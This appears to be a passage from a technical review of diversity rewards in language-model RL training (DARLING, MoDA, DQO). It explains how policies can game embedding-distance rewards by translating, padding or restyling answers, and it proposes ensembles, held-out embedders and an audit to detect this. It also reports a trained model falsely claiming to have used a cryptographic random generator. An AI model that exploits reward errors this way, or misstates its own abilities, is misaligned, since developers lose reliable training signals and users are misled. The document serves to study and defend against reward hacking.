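### Retraining by a competitor

*Forty Shades of Blue* includes DARLING as a baseline for its method, MoDA. It trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING twice, once on MoDA's data and once on DARLING's own type of data. For the latter, it used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

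In PreScience, one of the tests, a model proposes the title and abstract of a future paper based on a set of earlier ones. GSM8K is the collection of grade-school math problems used in the DQO experiments.

| Model | PreScience distance | PreScience quality | NoveltyBench quality | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.155 | 4.25 | 4.58 | 84.5% | 92.6% |
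| DARLING on MoDA's data | 0.541 | 2.33 | 5.24 | 63.5% | 92.8% |
| DARLING on WildChat | 0.192 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 77.9% | 91.8% |
| MoDA | 0.176 | 3.96 | 5.47 | 86.7% | 94.5% |

On MoDA's data, DARLING more than tripled the distance between proposals while their quality fell by almost half. This could be gaming, but the scores don't establish it. PreScience measures quality as similarity to the paper that researchers wrote next, so a good proposal that takes another direction can score low, and the test used only ten sets of earlier papers. Llama-3.1-8B also had a distance of 0.514 and a quality of 2.62 without any diversity training, so weak proposals alone can produce large distances and low scores. The paper prints none of the retrained model's texts.

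The drop on GSM8K is harder to dismiss, and it may come from DARLING's formula, which multiplies quality by diversity. Suppose seven of eight answers to an arithmetic problem are correct and equivalent, and the eighth is wrong. Each correct answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its diversity is 1/7, while the wrong answer differs from all seven and has a diversity of 1. If correct answers have a quality of 1, the wrong answer earns more whenever its quality is above 1/7. This can't happen with a checker that gives wrong answers zero, but it can with a reward model that gives partial credit for fluent text.

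Four fifths of MoDA's data are general instructions from a collection that includes mathematics problems, so such groups may have been common. The scores for five attempts fit this explanation, because the model could still solve the problems but no longer got the right answer each time. This can't be the full explanation, because the model also did worse with five attempts on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions about format. Its score there fell from 78.4% to 53.0%, and its five-attempt score fell from 83.4% to 57.3%.

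MoDA's developers ran this comparison, and they had more reason to tune their own method than DARLING. They don't report how they chose DARLING's settings or which quality model they used for it. The original DARLING experiments also used different base models for open-ended prompts. On WildChat, where the setup was closer to the original, the losses were smaller but didn't disappear. A developer would do well to apply DARLING only to prompts with several good answers, or to set the reward for wrong answers to zero.

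### What a policy could still exploit

A policy trained on a classifier's judgements gets a reward for every answer that the classifier wrongly labels as different. These errors probably follow patterns that the policy can learn to exploit, whereas random errors would only add noise. For example, the classifier may well label translations as different. Zhang and colleagues selected the WildChat prompts in their benchmark partly because the prompt and the desired answer were both in English, so the human labels probably include few translated pairs. If the classifier labelled the Korean fee proposal as different, that answer would get a diversity of 1, the same as the new idea.

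Before training, a developer can translate, pad and restyle a few hundred answers and count how often the classifier labels the result as different from the original. This would show which surface changes earn reward. The same test works for a summariser. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports overall accuracy but no test of this kind.

Length limits matter less for DARLING's open-ended training than for an embedder with a short limit, because two answers of at most 1,024 tokens fit easily within the classifier's 8,192-token limit. In mathematics, each solution could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and the paper gives no limit for that classifier. If it truncates long solutions, a policy could earn the reward by varying the beginning and repeating the rest. The benchmark's own classifier has room for only about 256 tokens from each of two long answers,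 so it can misjudge answers that differ only after that point.

Small differences in content are harder to exclude, because a classifier can label them correctly and still reward differences that are irrelevant to the request. In one published example, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several lines of reasons. The paper describes the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. But the user asked only for a shop, so the difference in reasons meets the definition of a surface change.

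The same thing happens when the prompt asks for a number between 1 and 100. The trained model picked 53 twice, with different explanations. In three of its four answers it also claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model can't run without outside tools.

Real variety increased too. In both examples, the trained model gave three different choices in four answers, while the untrained model gave only one. The added reasons may come from the diversity reward or from a quality model that favours longer answers, and we can't tell which from a few selected examples. For prompts that ask for a single item, the reward could extract the shop or the number and compare only that, so a second answer of Bellroy would count as a repeat whatever reasons came with it. Stories and arguments have no single item to extract, so the summariser's instructions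 or the classifier's labels have to determine which differences are too small to count.

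## Several embedders in the reward and a separate one for evaluation

Summarisers and classifiers change what the reward compares. A remedy that takes less compute is to keep the full text and measure distances with several embedders, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that a surface change with a large effect on one embedding has a small effect on another. A developer can also leave one embedder out of the reward, called a *held-out embedder*, and use it only to check the trained model.

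### Combining the distances

Typical distances differ between embedders, as the figures for single tokens in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and sentence-t5-base showed, so the same pair of texts can be far apart under one and close together under another. The developer therefore first standardises each embedder's distances:

z = (distance − μ) / τ

where μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of that embedder's distances on a fixed set of answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale the scores of language-model judges this way, and keep the fixed set separate from the data for training and final evaluation.

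The reward is then either the mean or the minimum of the z values. With the mean, a very large distance under one embedder can make up for a small one under another. With the minimum, an answer has to be far from the others under every embedder to get a high reward.

In an invented example, an English embedder puts the Korean "navy" 0.50 from its nearest neighbour and the English "teal" 0.15 from its own. A multilingual embedder gives 0.12 and 0.18. Both put a plain "navy" 0.10 from its nearest neighbour. On the fixed set, μ is 0.10 for both embedders, and τ is 0.05 for the English one and 0.04 for the multilingual one.

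| Answer | English embedder: distance (z) | Multilingual embedder: distance (z) | Mean z | Minimum z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Navy", plain | 0.10 (0) | 0.10 (0) | 0 | 0 |
| "Navy" in Korean | 0.50 (8.0) | 0.12 (0.5) | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| "Teal" | 0.15 (1.0) | 0.18 (2.0) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| "Navy" with padding | 0.36 (5.2) | 0.36 (6.5) | 5.85 | 5.2 |

The mean still ranks the Korean answer far above "teal", but the minimum ranks "teal" first. With the minimum, in a group of one Korean "navy", one "teal" and two plain "navy" answers, GRPO gives "teal" an advantage of +1.51 and the Korean answer +0.30, so training still makes the Korean answer slightly more likely.

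The result also depends on standardising against the fixed set. If the developer standardises within the response group instead, the Korean answer raises the English embedder's mean and standard deviation so much that "teal" falls below average. The minimum is then −0.15 for the Korean answer and −0.37 for "teal", so the Korean answer ranks first again.

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. Half of the padded answer is unrelated text, and the earlier model of padding gives it a distance of 0.36 under both embedders. Adding it to the group of four reduces the advantage of "teal" under the minimum from +1.51 to −0.17. As with the padded mathematics answers, the larger distance isn't an embedder error, so a third accurate embedder would not help.

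Compute is rarely an obstacle if the embedders are small. Chen and colleagues compared the time per training step with and without their diversity term, which uses one small embedder. On four tasks, steps with the term took between 2% less and 7% more time.

### Errors that the embedders share

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab analyse judges of quality, but the same algebra applies to embedders if each distance is treated as the true difference in content plus an error. For J embedders whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the mean is as accurate as that of

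effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent embedders. With ρ = 0.5, four embedders count as 1.6 and ten count as 1.8. However many the developer adds, the number never reaches 2.

Training also searches for answers whose distance is too large. If a generator draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

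√(2 × v × ln K)

plus any constant offset for the prompt, where v is the variance of the averaged error, provided that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Four embedders with ρ = 0.5 divide v by 1.6. The limit then reaches the single embedder's value for 100 candidates at about 1,600 candidates. This delays gaming but doesn't stop a training run that samples tens of thousands of answers. (The bound covers choosing from a list, so it is only a rough guide to GRPO.)

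Comparing the embedders in an ensemble also can't reveal an error they all share. If every embedder wrongly adds 0.2 to the distance of a padded answer, the distances are the same as if the embedders were accurate and the content differed by 0.2 more. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so agreement between embedders can't rule out gaming. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a human reader's judgement.

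### How alike embedders are

The best recent evidence comes from Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*. They used a language model to rewrite the texts of standard embedding tests in eight ways, including paraphrase, a switch between formal and informal style, expansion, summary and translation, and compared the scores of 16 embedders on the original and rewritten texts.

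On the English tests, all 11 embedders that Frank and Afli tried lost accuracy, by 8.4 points on average. Translation caused the largest losses, especially for English-only models such as all-MiniLM-L12-v2. Without the translations, the average loss was 4.6 points. Translating each text into its own random language usually lowered accuracy more than translating them all into the same one. This matters because a distance reward favours a group of answers in several languages. In their earlier test, paraphrase alone lowered every embedder's average score across 25 languages.

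But the embedders had partly different weaknesses. On the English tests, changes in length hurt every embedder except Llama-Nemotron-8B, which lost very little. Within three embedder families, larger models did better on translation, but the overall loss stayed around five points.

An ensemble should therefore help most against language switching, where embedders differ widely, as long as at least one member is multilingual and the reward uses the minimum. It should help less against restyling. But two embedders can lose the same number of points on different texts, so ρ can't be calculated from these losses in test scores.

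Embedders trained on the same data probably share more errors than these results suggest. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 would be a poor pair because they come from the same project and are both English models, so both are likely to give Korean text a large distance.

### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Researchers have much more experience with ensembles of reward models, which score quality, than with ensembles of embedders. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models pretrained with different random seeds worked better together than models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and that both kinds of ensemble beat a single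 model. Neither kind eliminated gaming, because all the members shared some errors.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the resources an ensemble needs by putting several small scoring layers on one shared language model and taking the minimum of their scores. An embedding-distance reward could similarly use several output layers on one embedder. But if the shared part drops everything after 256 word pieces or can't process Korean, every output layer has the same problem.

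Using different model families doesn't guarantee success either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the average judgement of four models: Qwen3-4B-Base itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging made the reward smoother than a single judge did, and accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, but later in training accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. This is the clearest warning that averaging several embedders may not prevent gaming, though one of the four judges was the model in training, and using the minimum score might have delayed the decline.

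Another option is to keep one model in the reward and use the others only to flag suspicious samples. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, do this for image generation. For each image they calculate

suspicion = win rate under the training reward − average win rate under the other reward models

where the win rate is the share of the batch that the image outscores. They apply the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, and report that penalising about 10% of each batch was enough to prevent gaming. They also tested the results on measures that were not part of the training reward, which makes this evidence stronger.

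The same rule flags translation but not padding in the "navy" example. Suppose a group of five answers contains a Korean "navy", a padded "navy", "teal" and two plain "navy" answers. The English embedder supplies the training reward, and the multilingual one is the check. The Korean answer outscores four of the five under the English embedder and two under the multilingual one, so its suspicion is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The padded answer and "teal" both get −0.2, so the rule doesn't separate padding from a new idea.

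### Why the training embedder is a poor judge

When training rewards embedding distance and the distance rises, the optimisation has worked, but the rise could come from new ideas, translations or padding. Measuring diversity with the training embedder is therefore little help in detecting gaming. A second measure is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training embedder.

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports two measures for MoDA on Infinite-Chat, a set of 100 open-ended prompts. The mean embedding distance of Qwen3-8B rose 265%, from 0.132 to 0.482, while a separate measure called the discriminator rose 18%, from 0.400 to 0.472.

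The paper doesn't make clear which embedder produced the first pair of numbers. It refers to an appendix for the exact model behind the metric, but the only embedder the appendix names is all-mpnet-base-v2, which the discriminator uses. The reward used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the metric probably did too.

The two percentages, 265% by distance and 18% by the discriminator, shouldn't be compared directly, because the scales differ. The distance is close to zero for near-identical answers, but the discriminator gives an average probability that two answers are different, and the untrained model already scores 0.400. One way to compare them is to use the run with the distance reward alone, which reached 0.993 by distance and 0.656 by the discriminator. MoDA's gain over the untrained model was 41% of that run's gain by distance and 28% by the discriminator, so the gap remains but is much smaller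 than the original percentages suggest.

The shorter MoDA run from the paper's comparison of rewards had covered 15% of the way by distance and 17% by the discriminator. If the runs differed mainly in length, the two measures rose together at first, and then the distance rose faster. This pattern is expected if later training increasingly exploited the embedder, but it could also appear if the discriminator responds less and less as answers spread out.

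In several other tests, the measures moved in opposite directions.

| Model and test | Mean distance, before and after MoDA | Discriminator, before and after MoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Infinite-Chat | 0.132 → 0.482 | 0.400 → 0.472 |
| Qwen3-8B, HypoBench | 0.144 → 0.547 | 0.384 → 0.480 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HypoBench | 0.207 → 0.324 | 0.469 → 0.410 |
| GLM-4-9B, NoveltyBench | 0.408 → 0.521 | 0.544 → 0.502 |
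| Llama-3.1-8B, PreScience | 0.514 → 0.470 | 0.461 → 0.472 |

HypoBench asks for hypotheses that could explain a dataset. The GLM row is the most suspicious because it covers the model and test where the needless preambles appeared. A rise in embedding distance alongside a fall in judged difference would be consistent with preambles that vary between roles.

The discriminator is only partly independent of the reward. It is a small network that takes the all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings of two answers and predicts whether they differ. A language model labelled its 5,816 pairs by testing for *entailment*, meaning that if one text is true, the other must be too. It labelled a pair as the same only if each answer entailed the other, judging by the first 200 tokens.

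That rule is vulnerable to padding. A plain answer doesn't entail a copy with an extra paragraph on another subject, so the pair counts as different if the extra text begins within the first 200 tokens. The paper also doesn't report the discriminator's accuracy on its test pairs. Broken answers can look diverse to any measure that ignores quality, and the run that scored highest on both measures used the distance reward alone and produced a model that had stopped answering properly.

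### DQO's other embedders and its judge

Chen and colleagues scored DQO with a language-model judge and measures based on word sequences, rather than with its training embedder. They also repeated training with other embedders, each used alone, including all-mpnet-base-v2, gte-small, bge-base-en-v1.5 and e5-base-v2.

Changing the embedder barely affected the results. On Dolly, the share of four-word sequences that were unique was 0.69 with the original embedder and 0.72 and 0.68 with two others, compared with 0.64 after training for quality alone. The paper concludes that DQO is robust to the choice of embedder.

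This shows that the method doesn't depend on one embedder, but it doesn't show that the policies learned to vary their content. Translation, padding and rewording all produce new word sequences, so they raise these scores too. A more informative test would measure the distances between each trained policy's outputs with all the other embedders. If a policy's outputs looked much more diverse under its own training embedder than under the rest, the policy would probably have learned to exploit that embedder's errors.

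The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave each of two models a diversity score from 0 to 1, but its instructions didn't define diversity. On Dolly it gave DQO 0.8 and the baseline 0.4, and one reason it listed was DQO's "markdown-like formatting, lists". For short stories it gave the same scores and credited DQO mainly with different character names and professions. Formatting is a surface change for most prompts, and different names and professions may be one too if the plots are the same.

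In a small human check, participants compared four answers from each model on 18 prompts and scored which model was more diverse. The participants and the judge both favoured DQO on the same 16 prompts. On each of the other two, either the participants or the judge was neutral, and the judge preferred the baseline on one of them.

The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation calculated from its published scores is 0.41. With only 18 prompts, the true correlation could be zero. The participants also judged only diversity, so they may have given weight to lists and headings, as Qiu and colleagues' readers did.

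### An audit

A developer can combine these checks into an audit that starts before training.

**1. Rewrite fixed answers.** Take a few hundred answers to typical prompts and make four copies of each. Translate one, turn one into a list with headings, add unrelated text to one, and restyle the last. Then write a second answer to each prompt with different content in the same style, and calculate

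surface ratio = mean distance to the rewritten copy / mean distance to the answer with different content

A ratio above 1 means the surface change gets a higher reward than new content does. In the "navy" example, the ratio for translation is 0.50 / 0.15 = 3.3 under the English embedder and 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67 under the multilingual one. For padding, the ratios are 2.4 and 2.0, respectively. For restyling, Adeola's figures give a ratio of about 21.

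The ratio depends heavily on the second answer. *Sentence Smith* (2025) offers one way to make controlled pairs. It turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part of it (by adding a negation, for example), and generates a new sentence from the changed graph. An entailment model then checks that the meaning changed as intended. The wording stays as close as possible to the original, which isolates content well, but such small edits make the ratio look high. For a reward meant to encourage new ideas, the second answer should contain a new idea.

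The rewrites also need checking, because a bad translation changes the content. Frank and Afli had three people rate 100 examples of each type of rewrite from 1 to 5 and required an average of at least 3. The rewrites averaged 4.09 for quality, which included keeping the meaning.

They also compared those ratings with how far each rewrite moved the text's embedding in Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small. For most types of rewrite, the correlation was only about −0.20, so even rewrites that people considered faithful often moved the embedding a long way. An audit should look at the largest ratios as well as the average, because training will favour whichever change earns the most reward.

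**2. Cleaning the trained model's answers.** Researchers can sample answers to the same prompts before and after training, translate them all into one language, strip the formatting, remove text that doesn't respond to the prompt, and measure the distances again. If training raised the mean distance from 0.15 to 0.45 in the raw answers, but only from 0.13 to 0.20 in the cleaned ones, then about three quarters of the gain came from the surface.

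**3. Evaluation should use a held-out embedder from another family,** with a different base model and different training data. It should also be multilingual if the policy might switch languages. Embedders with different scales can be compared by dividing each rise by that embedder's distance for new content from step 1. For example, if a new idea raises the distance by 0.15 on the training embedder and 0.18 on the held-out one, a rise of 0.30 on the first corresponds to two new ideas and a rise of 0.09 on the second to half an idea.

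**4. Count classes with a sameness classifier.** The classifier first has to pass the test described earlier, on the rewrites from step 1.

Readers can compare pairs of cleaned answers without knowing which model wrote them, and judge whether someone who has read one would benefit from the other. They should also mark answers that don't respond to the prompt, so that nonsense doesn't count as variety. With 200 pairs from each model, a difference of ten percentage points between models is about two standard errors.

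| Step | Result that points to gaming | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewrites | A ratio above 1 shows that gaming would pay, but not that it happens | All ratios are well below 1 |
| Cleaned answers | Most of the gain in distance disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Held-out embedder | Distance rises much less than under the training embedder | Distance rises as much, and the held-out embedder's own ratios are low |
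| Sameness classifier | The number of classes stays level while distance rises | The number of classes rises, and the classifier passed its test on the rewrites |
| Readers | They find no more useful differences than before training | They find clearly more |

No single automatic measure can show whether the embedders in the ensemble share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in one outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble, and they recommend two outside measures that work in different ways. A classifier and a group of readers differ more in how they work than two embedders do. If the classifier and the readers disagree about a sample, the developer should read it.

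The developer also has to avoid using the held-out embedder for any decision about training. Suppose a developer saves 20 *checkpoints* (copies of the model from different stages of training) and keeps the one with the largest held-out distance. Even if all 20 are equally diverse, the chosen checkpoint's score will be too high by an average of almost 1.9 standard deviations of the measurement error, if those errors are independent and normal. The choice also favours checkpoints that exploit errors the two embedders share. Using the held-out distance to set the reward's weight or decide when to stop training creates the same problems. The developer then needs another embedder that was not used for those choices, and a new set of prompts, for the final report.
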